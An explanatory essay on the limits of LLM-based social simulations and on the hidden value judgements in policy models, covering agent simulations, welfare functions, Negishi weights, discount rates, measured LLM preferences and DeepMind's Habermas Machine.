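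In a more direct test, they also told 43 LLMs to act as employers hiring a dishwasher. One applicant had a year's experience and asked for between $12 and $17 an hour, while the other had none and asked for $13. In half the scenarios, a minimum wage raised any lower request to $15. The simulated employers then hired workers with more experience, as real employers had in an earlier field experiment by Horton. But the size of the effect depended heavily on whether the instructions mentioned normal pay. The minimum wage raised the average experience of the person hired by about one month when they didn't, and by about three months when they gave $12 as the typical request.

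The simulated employers also had to hire somebody. That makes sense for a study of whom employers choose, and the field experiment had found little reduction in hiring. But if a ministry reused the design to ask whether a minimum wage destroys jobs, the simulation would never show any job losses, because the instructions don't let employers decline to hire.

So LLMs can get the direction of a response right, at least in a familiar case. Their estimates of its size deserve much less trust, and the size determines whether the benefit costs 8,000 or 80,000.

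### What the researcher has to decide

When simulated people interact, there are many more choices like the dishwasher's typical wage. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, propose describing each round of a simulation in five steps:

1. Determine what each simulated person sees.
2. Determine who acts in this round.
3. Have the LLM choose an action for each of them.
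4. Update their memories and beliefs.
5. Update their surroundings, such as prices, rules and who is in contact with whom.

The LLM mainly contributes the third step. Researchers have to design the others, and Li and Tao complain that researchers often do this implicitly, through prompt wording or the order in which the software runs.

Each of these choices could change the forecast for the benefit:

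- Starting information. If half of the 1,000 workers never hear about the benefit and 40% of the rest cut their hours, there will be 200 claimants instead of 400. A simulation that describes the benefit in everyone's instructions has already excluded this.
- Order of turns. If workers decide one at a time and see what earlier ones did, a few early refusals may put off the rest. This can't happen if they all decide at once.
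- Rules of interaction. In a single group chat, everyone hears about a successful claim immediately. In a real town, the news might take months to spread.
- The environment. If employers offer only full-time shifts, almost nobody can cut their hours, whatever they would prefer. A simulation made up of conversations between workers contains no such employers.

Some researchers expect these problems to shrink as simulated individuals become more realistic. More realism would help simulate the decision to cut hours, but even with a perfect imitation of a worker, the model would still need information about what shifts the employer offers. Others worry that writing down all the rules would bring back the rigidity of older agent-based models. Li and Tao acknowledge the tension but reply that leaving out explicit rules only moves the assumptions to where they are harder to inspect. This seems right,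 and the dishwasher example supports it.

### The same Germans in two languages

Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, show how much such choices can matter. They turned 514 German survey respondents into simulated people and tracked their support for ending approvals of new combustion-engine cars from 2035. Each simulated person started with the respondent's real answer on a scale from 1 to 6. In each of 16 simulated quarters, GPT-4o mini received the person's profile and recent answers, along with current support in their state and in Germany, and then answered again.

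In one set of runs, the researchers introduced no outside events. Support still rose, and many simulated people who had started in the middle of the scale moved to 6. The researchers had instructed them to treat their original answer as an anchor and to change it only for a clear reason.

Part of the explanation may be that the simulation fed its own results back into itself. One simulated 65-year-old woman mentioned that 73.1% of her state supported the policy, a figure that came from the other simulated people. The difference in questions may also have contributed, since the survey asked whether respondents would vote for a party that backed such a policy, while the published prompt asks how strongly the simulated people support the policy itself.

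The researchers ran the simulation in German and in English, with two versions of the summary at the top of each profile, one emphasising climate concerns and one neutral. Without events, average support rose by similar amounts in all four versions, but the answers were distributed differently. With the neutral summary, most people from the middle of the scale ended at 6 under the German prompt but were spread over 4, 5 and 6 under the English one. When the researchers added events such as rising electricity prices, the averages diverged too. Torkayesh and colleagues conclude that their framework is highly sensitive to the prompt. They used one small, older model, and a newer one might be less sensitive, but a ministry would have to test that before relying on it.

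### Why the average person is a bad guide

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, are more concerned about simulated people behaving too much alike. *Position*, their slides for the paper's 2026 conference version, illustrates this with a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average of everyone's guesses, from 0 to 100. The LLMs' guesses matched real players' on average but varied too little.

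A simulation can get the average right and still get the total wrong. Suppose a factory has 100 workers. One will cut her hours whatever the others do, a second will do so once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up cutting their hours. If a simulation has every worker wait for the average number of colleagues, about 50, nobody cuts their hours. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, which Wu and colleagues cite, work this way.

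The tendency to give every simulated person the most likely answer, described earlier for opinion surveys, would also make the benefit forecast wrong. If each of 1,000 workers had a 40% chance of cutting their hours, the simulation would show all of them keeping the same hours and would again forecast zero claims.

Variety among simulated people doesn't always matter this much. LLM simulations with fairly similar residents have still reproduced the classic result that mild preferences about neighbours lead to segregated neighbourhoods. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to study broad collective patterns, and only when researchers can test whether those patterns survive changes to the prompt. They also warn that a seemingly interesting group pattern may arise because the LLM fails to keep its characters consistent over time.

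### Convincing conversation

Unlike equations, LLM simulations provide a plain-language explanation from every simulated person. But an LLM can write a convincing speech for a voter without choosing as that voter would, so a believable explanation doesn't show that the behaviour is believable too.

One simulated German gave the phase-out the highest score in every round, citing personal values and a moral obligation to protect the climate. When the researchers gave the same simulated person a neutral summary, the score fell to 4 in the third round and stayed there. The wording of the summary had caused the difference, but the fluent explanation didn't mention it.

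In *Too human to model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026) argue that realistic talk can even make a simulation less useful. They start from a standard model of how a new product spreads, in which the share of people who adopt it each year is (p + qF)(1 − F). F is the share who already have it, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other adopters. If p is 0.01, q is 0.15 and F is 20%, another 3.2% of people adopt it that year. A researcher who doubts the value of q can change it and see how adoption changes.

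Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the equation with LLM characters, such as the enthusiast Novy and the traditionalist Stony. The researcher now has to decide whether one conversation can represent a year of contact, how many turns it should last and whether to forbid small talk. If the product spreads implausibly fast, the researcher has no parameter like q to adjust and has to rewrite prompts by trial and error. They think LLM characters are better suited to training, role play and helping people think through decisions.

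### Nobody can check the policy that wasn't adopted

Suppose the ministry simulates two versions of the benefit, one with the sharp cut-off and one that shrinks gradually as earnings rise, and adopts the gradual one because it looks cheaper. It will eventually learn what the gradual version costs, but not what the cut-off would have cost in the same country in the same years, so it can't check the difference on which it based the decision. Errors are even harder to detect when a simulation wrongly forecasts that a good policy will fail, because the government drops the policy and never sees the results that could expose the mistake.

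Researchers can test a simulation on past policies, but this is less informative for LLMs than for older models. Wu and colleagues point out that the training data may include what happened next, and that an LLM may recognise an event even after researchers remove the date, place and names. The LLM could then score well by recalling the outcome rather than predicting it.

Li and Tao suggest changing one part of the simulation at a time, rewording the prompts, repeating the runs and reporting the whole range of results. These checks would expose a forecast that depends on the prompt's language, but they can't show that a stable forecast is correct. For example, the model with fixed working hours would forecast zero claims in every run.

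### A simulation that wasn't used as a forecast

The best reply to these criticisms is that a simulation can be useful without forecasting anything. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, spent 16 months building one with a university's emergency preparedness team. They worked mainly with five officials: the senior directors for disaster recovery and for reputation management, the director for social media, and two emergency specialists.

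The first version had 100 simulated students reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The officials were interested in misinformation but doubted that anyone could check the results, since much of the real conversation would be private. The researchers therefore switched to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, because they could watch the real ceremony. The next version had 500 simulated students, and the officials quickly pointed out missing elements, including aisles, volunteer coordinators and people with disabilities.

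By late April 2025, the simulation had 3,000 people and a realistic stadium. It showed crowds colliding well before they reached the exits because students were heading for distant ones. The officials used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers for that year's ceremony.

The researchers then observed the ceremony in May. More than half the people there were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed near their seats as students went to find them. The simulation had contained no families, so the volunteers had trained with recordings that left out more than half the crowd. The researchers rebuilt the simulation with about 13,000 people, including families. GPT-4.1 chose what people did and said, while ordinary rules controlled how they moved. Three of the officials judged that the new simulation matched a normal departure, which takes about 20 minutes.

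In August they used this version to explore severe weather and bomb threats. Moving the coordinators around made little difference to how long it took for 80% of people to get out. Opening an unused northwest exit cut the time by 23% in the severe weather scenario. An official suggested another exit behind the stage, which did worse, and the team dropped the idea. The project led to three proposals:

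| Proposal | What the university did |
|---|---|
| Train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat | Adopted |
| Use different evacuation procedures for different kinds of emergency | Adopted |
| Open the northwest exit | Sent for a feasibility review |

The simulation changed how an institution works, which most LLM simulations have not done. But the researchers validated the model only against a routine ceremony where nothing went wrong. They didn't observe people under threat or test whether the new training or procedures make anyone safer. They also didn't compare the system with a conventional crowd model, which might have found the same exit without an LLM.

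Li and colleagues describe how the officials trusted the simulation enough to explore emergencies once it had matched the routine departure. Lucas's objection applies to this move from routine to emergency, because people who stroll out looking for their parents may behave very differently after a bomb threat. The officials seem to have understood some of this. One said the simulation was only as good as the information they gave it, and the exit still had to go through the normal review.

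The researchers think this approach works best for recurring, observable events, where officials control what they want to change and can discuss the results in practical terms. They give hospital staffing and transit disruptions as examples, and are more doubtful about national security or long-term climate policy. A new benefit falls somewhere in between, because a ministry controls the rules but has no earlier claims to observe.

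Much of the simulation's value came from its mistakes. One official noticed that everyone in the simulation moved at the same speed and asked about people who need a ramp, a need nobody had raised in earlier interviews. Similarly, a benefits officer who sees a forecast of no claims from 1,000 people just above the limit might ask what would happen if they worked a little less.

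## Where do value judgements enter a model that looks neutral?

Even if a simulation predicted every effect of a policy correctly, a government would still have to choose between policies that help different people. Suppose a ministry is comparing three policies and knows how well off each one would leave three equally large groups:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Worst-off group |
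|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 1 | 22 | 108 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 189 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

An official who adds up the scores will choose policy A, one who multiplies them will choose B, and one who cares only about the worst-off group will choose C. All three accept every fact in the table but disagree about how much a gain to one group should count against a loss to another. Nobody can rank the policies without taking some view on that.

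Each official uses a different social welfare function. Adding is the utilitarian rule, under which a point counts the same whoever gets it. Economists name the worst-off rule after the philosopher John Rawls. Multiplying gives weight to proportional changes, so it ranks B above A because group 3's score triples while the other two groups each lose about a quarter of theirs. Any software that reports a "best" policy or combines people's votes on statements applies some rule of this kind.

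Publishing the effects on each group and letting ministers rank the policies is better than hiding the ranking rule, but it is not neutral, because somebody still has to choose the groups. If the ministry merges groups 2 and 3 and reports only their average, the report no longer shows the people who score 1. Policy A then scores 12 for group 1 and 5 for the merged group, B scores 9 and 5, and C scores 4 and 4. A now looks at least as good as B and C for everyone, so even an official who cares only about the worst-off has no reason to prefer either of them.

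### A tax designed by trial and error

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) lets an AI system set the taxes in a small simulated economy. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The workers are neural networks that learn by trial and error which actions raise their scores, and a simulated planner learns at the same time which taxes raise its own. The planner sets rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is returned to the workers in equal shares. Because the workers adapt to the taxes, the design avoids the assumption of fixed behaviour that Lucas criticised. High earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

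In one set of experiments, the planner's score was:

equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. The learned tax scored over 12% higher than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez with four workers, and 8.6% higher with ten.

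Equality times productivity sounds like a fair compromise, but the formula contains a strong judgement that is easy to miss. With four workers, multiplying it out gives:

score = 0 × richest + ⅔ × second + 1⅓ × third + 2 × poorest

The score multiplies equality by productivity. An extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing to it, because the loss in equality exactly cancels the gain in productivity, while an extra coin for the poorest counts double. The formula also has no term for effort, so two economies with the same distribution of coins score the same even if everyone in one works twice as hard. These choices may be defensible, but a minister who heard only "equality times productivity" would be unlikely to guess them.

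If the scores in the opening table were coins, this formula would score policy A at 11, B at 13 and C at 12. B still wins, as it does under the simple product, but the order of A and C changes.

An earlier paper on the system, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that the learned tax raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. Multiplying equality by productivity gives a combined score about 31% higher (1.47 × 0.89 = 1.31). Someone who cared only about output would count the same result as an 11% loss.

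Zheng and colleagues also trained the planner on a second objective, a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, which unlike the first subtracts effort. They call it utilitarian, but they weight each worker's utility by the inverse of income, and an ordinary utilitarian would weight everyone equally. The learned tax again beat Saez's formula, by over 8% with four workers and 2% with ten.

Changing the objective changed which of the older taxes looked better. Saez's formula always beat a simplified US federal income tax on the second objective, but the federal tax often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The learned taxes were similar under both objectives with four workers, but with ten, equality times productivity led to lower rates overall. A user can only find out how much the choice of objective matters by running the simulation with both.

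Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for real policy. They also warn that somebody could manipulate a future, larger version of their simulation to increase inequality and hide this behind an AI system's results.

### Climate models that take global inequality as given

Integrated assessment models combine a model of the economy with one of the climate, and governments use them to judge how far to cut emissions. Many divide the world into regions and find the plan that maximises a weighted sum of the regions' welfare. In these models, extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. A common version sets a person's utility equal to the logarithm of their consumption c, so one more dollar adds 1/c. A dollar is then worth 25 times as much to someone who consumes $2,000 a year as to someone who consumes $50,000.

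With equal weights, this assumption leads to a plan that has little to do with the climate. The quickest way to raise total welfare is to move money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal. To prevent this, modellers multiply each region's utility by a Negishi weight, which takes its name from the economist Takashi Negishi. The weight is the inverse of what an extra dollar adds to utility:

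weight = 1 ÷ (1/c) = c

A person who consumes $50,000 therefore counts 25 times as much as one who consumes $2,000. If a dollar moves from the first to the second, the weighted loss is 50,000 × 1/50,000 = 1 and the weighted gain is 2,000 × 1/2,000 = 1. The loss and gain cancel, so the model's recommended policies never include such a transfer.

*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) collects modellers' reasons for using the weights. One group wrote that without them, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Others considered transfers on that scale unrealistic. Alan Manne, who helped build the MERGE model, described the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights". The weights also produce a single global carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

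Another defence is that the calculation was never meant as an ethical judgement. Negishi proved that maximising a suitably weighted sum finds the outcome that competitive markets would reach, so the weights can be used to simulate markets. Lang quotes William Nordhaus, who built the regional model RICE, as saying that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling ethical force.

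This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it doesn't justify telling a minister that the result is "optimal". Stanton thought it extremely likely that many, if not most, users of the results didn't know about the weights. Technical descriptions usually referred to equalising the shadow price of capital across regions, which few people outside economics would recognise as a statement about whose welfare counts. She suggested, among other remedies, that modellers publish results with and without the weights.

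Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, made such a comparison with RICE. He gave everyone's welfare equal weight but ruled out transfers between countries, so that any difference would come from climate policy alone. With a single world carbon price, equal weights raised the best price for 2025 by about 15%. When he let prices differ, they rose in rich countries and fell in poor ones, and total world emissions were 21% lower than with Negishi weights.

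Most of the rise in the single price came from Africa, the poorest region in the model. Additional warming harms Africa most, its population grows fastest, and the best world carbon price for it is more than twice the best one for the United States. Negishi weights give Africans' welfare the least weight per person, so they give little weight to the region that warming harms most.

Lang shows mathematically that equal weights don't always favour stricter climate policy. If poor countries suffered little from warming but paid heavily to cut emissions, equal weights could lower the carbon price. So a critic needs to run a model with both equal and unequal weights before concluding that the unequal weights bias it towards inaction.

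Lang lists RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH as models that use Negishi weights, but REMIND can also run without them. In *80 optimization*, a page of REMIND's documentation, its developers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research still offer a Negishi mode but recommend a "Nash" mode for most purposes. In Nash mode, each region maximises its own welfare and trades with the others, and no weights are used. The developers say that this mode gives the same result in a fraction of the time, although under the default settings the results differ because regions benefit from one another's experience with new technologies.

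If the two modes can reach the same result, deleting the weights doesn't remove the value judgement, because both modes still take each region's current wealth as the starting point. Someone who searched the Nash code for unequal weights would find none and might wrongly conclude that the model is neutral about inequality.

### How much the future counts

Stanton accuses the modellers of trying to have it both ways. In their models, a dollar matters less to the rich if the rich live in the future, but not if they live in another country today. The first half of this enters through the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a model reduces the value of future gains and losses. Many models use a formula from the economist Frank Ramsey:

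r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is pure time preference, the discount applied to outcomes only because they occur in the future. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, η is 1.

The best-known dispute about these numbers followed the review of climate economics that Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. Stern called for strong action soon, while Nordhaus favoured a slower start. They used these values:

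| | ρ | η | g | r | Value today of a loss of 1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 4.7 billion |

The last column is 1 trillion divided by (1 + r)¹⁰⁰. With Stern's numbers, it would be worth spending about 53 times as much today to prevent the same loss. The Cato Institute, in *how should we value future*, calls climate models' results fragile to the discount rate and notes that Stern also estimated higher damages than other economists did. The two men therefore disagreed about facts as well as values, but a factor of 53 would outweigh most disagreements about damage.

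More of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus comes from η and g than from ρ, which roughly stands for how much each man cared about future generations. If Stern had changed only his ρ, to 1.5%, his rate would have been 2.8% and the loss would be worth 63 billion. If he had kept his ρ and used Nordhaus's η and g, the rate would have been 4.1% and the loss would be worth 18 billion. Growth is a forecast that could turn out right or wrong, but no future observation could show that the right ρ is 0.1%.

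The meaning of η is less obvious, because it applies to any comparison between richer and poorer people. With η at 2, a dollar is worth 625 times as much (25 × 25) to the person who consumes $2,000 as to the one who consumes $50,000. Using this value across generations sharply reduces the weight given to future climate damage, because our descendants are assumed to be richer. Using it across countries would give far more weight to damage in poor ones, but Negishi weights cancel that effect. A model that uses both this η and Negishi weights therefore reduces how much today's generation should pay to benefit richer people in the future, without giving similar priority to people in poor countries today.

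Each side had a principled reason for its numbers. Nordhaus chose his so that the model would match the returns people earn on capital. If other investments return 5.5%, a dollar invested there could leave future people better off than a dollar spent on cutting emissions. Many modellers still follow this approach. According to IAMC's *Macro-economy*, the version of REMIND that includes land use produces an interest rate of 5–6% when growth is 2–3%, in line with capital markets. Stern saw no ethical reason to count people less because they are born later, and his 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity doesn't survive. A market rate reflects how living people trade off their own present and future consumption. The unborn don't take part in that market, so we can't settle what we owe them by looking at the rate, although it does indicate what the money could earn elsewhere.

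Experts disagree less about discount rates than this dispute suggests. In a survey by Drupp and co-authors (2015), the median long-term rate recommended by 197 experts was 2%, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. The modeller's choice within this range still makes a large difference. A loss of 1 trillion in 100 years is worth 370 billion today at 1%, but 52 billion at 3%.

### Values that nobody wrote down

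The Stern Review used a pure time discount rate of 0.1% a year, which anyone who objects can find and replace. When a ministry asks an LLM which of three policies is best, the answer also depends on some weighting of gains and losses, but nobody chose that weighting or wrote it down.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such weightings from the outside, as follows:

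1. Describe two possible states of the world and ask the LLM which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".
2. Repeat the question several times, then swap the two options and ask again, in case the LLM favours one letter.
3. Find the scores that best explain all the answers. If outcome x has an average score μ(x) with variance σ²(x), the chance of choosing x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ turns the gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%.
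4. To compare lives, vary the number of people N and their country, and fit a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b for each country. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that scores the same as a given number in the other.

For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives scored the same as 1 Japanese life. Chinese lives scored above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. In a comparison by religion, about 10 Christian lives scored the same as 1 atheist life. If asked directly, GPT-4o might answer that it has no preference between nationalities, so a ministry that tested it with one direct question could easily miss the pattern.

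One possible innocent explanation for Pakistan ranking above the United States is that the LLM had learned to treat help as doing more good in poor countries, but this can't explain Japan's position.

The main evidence that these scores are meaningful is their consistency. If an LLM answered at random, it would often prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, this happened in under 1% of sampled triples. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models also named their highest-scoring option over 60% of the time, which suggests the scores have some connection to what a model writes when it isn't forced to choose between two options. But choosing a painting to save is very different from comparing health budgets, and the study doesn't test whether the country rates affect policy advice.

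Mazeika and colleagues tested whether an LLM's preferences depend on the wording of the question. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and the option labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs. GPT-4o's scores were strongly correlated across these versions.

But they report no such check for the exchange rates between countries, and the general result doesn't necessarily apply to those rates. Their list of outcomes ranges from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. An LLM that ranks the kayak above the asteroid in every language will produce a high correlation, even if small differences between countries change with each rewording.

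Because of the logarithm in step 4, small differences in b produce large differences in the exchange rate. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries. An exchange rate of 10 to 1 then requires a gap of only 1.15 between their values of b, on a scale where scores run roughly from −3 to 3. An error of 0.35 in that gap would double or halve the rate. The figure of 10 is therefore much less certain than the finding that GPT-4o's answers weren't neutral between countries. It also describes one model from 2024, so anyone using a newer model would have to measure the rate again.

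The two-letter format raises a further doubt, because an LLM that values all lives equally cannot answer "neither". Mazeika and colleagues found that models with no clear preference often give the same letter regardless of the order. GPT-4o tended towards "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 result. This correction is sensible and made the scores fit better, but it would not remove a slight tilt towards one country that appears only because the LLM had to choose.

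They also tried to change a small LLM's preferences by training it to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions outside the training data. But the assembly's design involved value judgements too. For each question, the assembly consisted of six simulated Americans, each randomly made a Democrat or a Republican, with no independents. The instructions told Democrats not to assume far-left ideologies and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. These instructions push the two parties in different ways, and they helped determine what counted as the citizens' view.

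### Reading a formula and questioning an LLM

All policy analysis contains value judgements, as Negishi weights and discount rates show, but they are much easier to isolate in a formula than in an LLM. Stanton found the weights by reading published descriptions of the models. Lang could then replace them in RICE, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and report that the carbon price rose by 15%. Nobody can set GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives to 1 and rerun a policy ranking with everything else unchanged. Training a model towards an assembly's answers changes many preferences at once.

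A tester also can't be sure of having found all of an LLM's values. The discount formula has only three numbers, so a critic can check all of them. Testing an LLM covers only the comparisons the tester thought to ask about, and someone who checks nationality may never think to check religion.

Mazeika and colleagues predicted an LLM's preferences from its internal activations. In larger models, this worked almost as well as fitting scores directly to the models' answers, which is evidence that the preferences aren't just noise in the answers. But the method doesn't show where a preference came from, and it still depends on a list of questions that someone chose.

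The AI Economist falls between the two. Its objective fits on one line, and a few minutes of algebra show that the richest worker's coins have zero weight in it. But Zheng and colleagues say the tax schedules it learned can't be explained intuitively. In the four-worker economy, the highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest rates fell on the brackets on either side. A finance minister could defend the goal of such a tax but would struggle to explain the rates to someone who earned 100 coins.

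In practice, though, formulas have not always been easy to scrutinise. By Stanton's account, the weights had been in print for years while most users knew nothing about them, and understanding them takes a fair amount of economics. By contrast, almost anyone can ask an LLM to choose between pairs of options. A journalist with no technical training could discover that a chatbot treats two nationalities differently, but would have found it much harder to understand the shadow price of capital.

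Human officials have unwritten values too, and theirs are harder to test than an LLM's, because a researcher can't ask an official the same question thousands of times with the options reversed. On the other hand, a minister can ask an official for reasons and get a second opinion from someone with a different background. An independent second opinion may be harder to get from LLMs, because Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as they grow more capable. Two ministries that buy from different companies might get the same bias and mistake it for confirmation. This would be especially awkward in foreign policy if the shared bias favoured some countries over others.

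A ministry can avoid some of this by asking the LLM only what each policy would do to each group, then applying one or more social welfare functions of its own to the answers. If the same policy wins under the sum, the product and the worst-off rule, the choice of rule hardly matters. If different policies win, as in the opening table, ministers can see that they are choosing between groups. The LLM's values can still affect its estimates, for example if it underestimates how badly a loss would hurt people it rates poorly, as some models did with marginalised groups. But if it estimates that group 3 will end up with a score of 1, the ministry can at least check that with group 3.

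## Does an AI mediator find common ground or the majority's ground?

A government can ask people to write down what they value instead of guessing. Someone still has to turn the answers into a text the group can accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt to have AI do this. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with over 5,000 people in the UK, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

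### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talk to each other. Each question takes about 15 minutes and goes like this:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing their opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. An LLM drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions. DeepMind had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
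3. A smaller model, called the reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes and holds a simulated election. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The participants read these winners and rank them, and a real election under the same rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The LLM uses the critiques to draft new candidates, which go through the same two elections.
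7. Each person chooses between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The participants have the final say, but only over the statements that got through the simulated election. For every 16 drafts, they see one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the candidate drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

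### Three people against two

Suppose the machine has three drafts for a group of five. M expresses the majority's view, N expresses the minority's, and C is a compromise. Three people rank them M, C, N and the other two rank them N, C, M. The second column below shows the election if the reward model predicts everyone's ranking correctly, and the third shows it if the model wrongly predicts that one member of the majority prefers C to M.

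| Pair | All predictions correct | One prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| M against C | M wins 3–2 | C wins 3–2 |
| M against N | M wins 3–2 | M wins 3–2 |
| C against N | C wins 3–2 | C wins 3–2 |
| Statement the group sees | M | C |

If the model predicts everyone's preferences correctly, M beats C, even though two people like M least and nobody ranks C last. A single wrong prediction could make C win instead. The group might be happier with that compromise, but its own votes would have rejected it. The opposite mistake is just as possible. If one of the three really preferred C and the model missed it, the group would see M and might never learn that a more popular draft existed.

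The election rule also contains a value judgement of the kind described in the previous section, because it uses rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the three would rate M at 10, C at 9 and N at 0, while the two would rate N at 10, C at 8 and M at 0. Adding up the ratings gives C 43 points, M 30 and N 20, and the worst-off rule also picks C. An earlier version of the system used social welfare functions, including these two. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, several of the developers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) object that such functions assume we can weigh one person's strength of feeling against another's. Such functions also reward exaggeration, since a majority member who wanted M could rate C at 0. These are good reasons to use rankings, but rankings allow a solid majority with a mild preference to outvote a minority with a strong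 one.

How far we can trust the machine therefore depends a lot on the reward model. DeepMind trained it on real participants' rankings, and it predicted people's choices better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model without that training. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system. But they point out that a fair election needs the model to be equally accurate for everyone, and that LLMs may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write standard English. If so, each of these people would still have one vote in the simulated election, but the model would cast it for the wrong draft more often.

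*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts the Habermas Machine, which infers what people want, with systems that ask them directly. Few people would want to rank 16 long paragraphs, so some prediction is probably unavoidable. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's predictions about them and letting them correct any mistakes.

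### What the group statements contained

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. In each round, the other members compared one statement from the human mediator with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

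The human mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. Its statements still received stronger endorsement after the researchers corrected for length. A panel of 155 people who hadn't taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

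The researchers then measured how much weight the statements gave to each side. They used software to turn every opinion and statement into numbers and placed each one on a line between "no" and "yes". Suppose "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, the majority's opinions average 0.8 and the minority's average 0.2. A statement that gave the minority a weight of 0.29 would be at about 0.63 (0.29 × 0.2 + 0.71 × 0.8).

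The average minority made up 29% of its group, and the first statements gave it a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appealed to the majority, so the minority objected, and the revision gave more weight to those objections. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64–68% of cases. Groups also ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions a machine wrote without them, so the preference wasn't only due to the revised statement coming later.

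This is good evidence that the machine doesn't simply write down the majority's view, but weaker evidence that the minority would recognise its own view in the text. In the example, going from 0.29 to 0.36 would move the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58, and a writer could do that by making every sentence vaguer. The measure records how far a text leans towards yes or no, but not whether it includes the minority's reasons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues themselves call the method imperfect, because good common ground often involves a new idea, not just a blend of the original opinions.

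### How people's opinions moved

Participants also rated their own position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80–20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three main experiments, the share of groups where everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

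This movement was more often towards the majority than away from it. The side that started larger grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the smaller side grew in 20–26%. In another set of 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, and their agreement didn't change. So reading others' opinions was not enough to cause the shift.

But the AI didn't necessarily cause the convergence. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged by a similar amount in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. They suggest that the procedure may be responsible, whoever does the writing. In this procedure, which mediators call caucusing, the mediator deals with each person separately and then proposes something to all of them.

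It is unclear why the procedure has this effect. A well-written compromise may persuade people, or they may go along with a text because it is labelled as the group's view. People who only read each other's opinions saw no such text. Tessler, Evans and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved towards the majority. In surveys, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure. Both findings count against simple conformity, though people aren't always aware of why they changed their minds.

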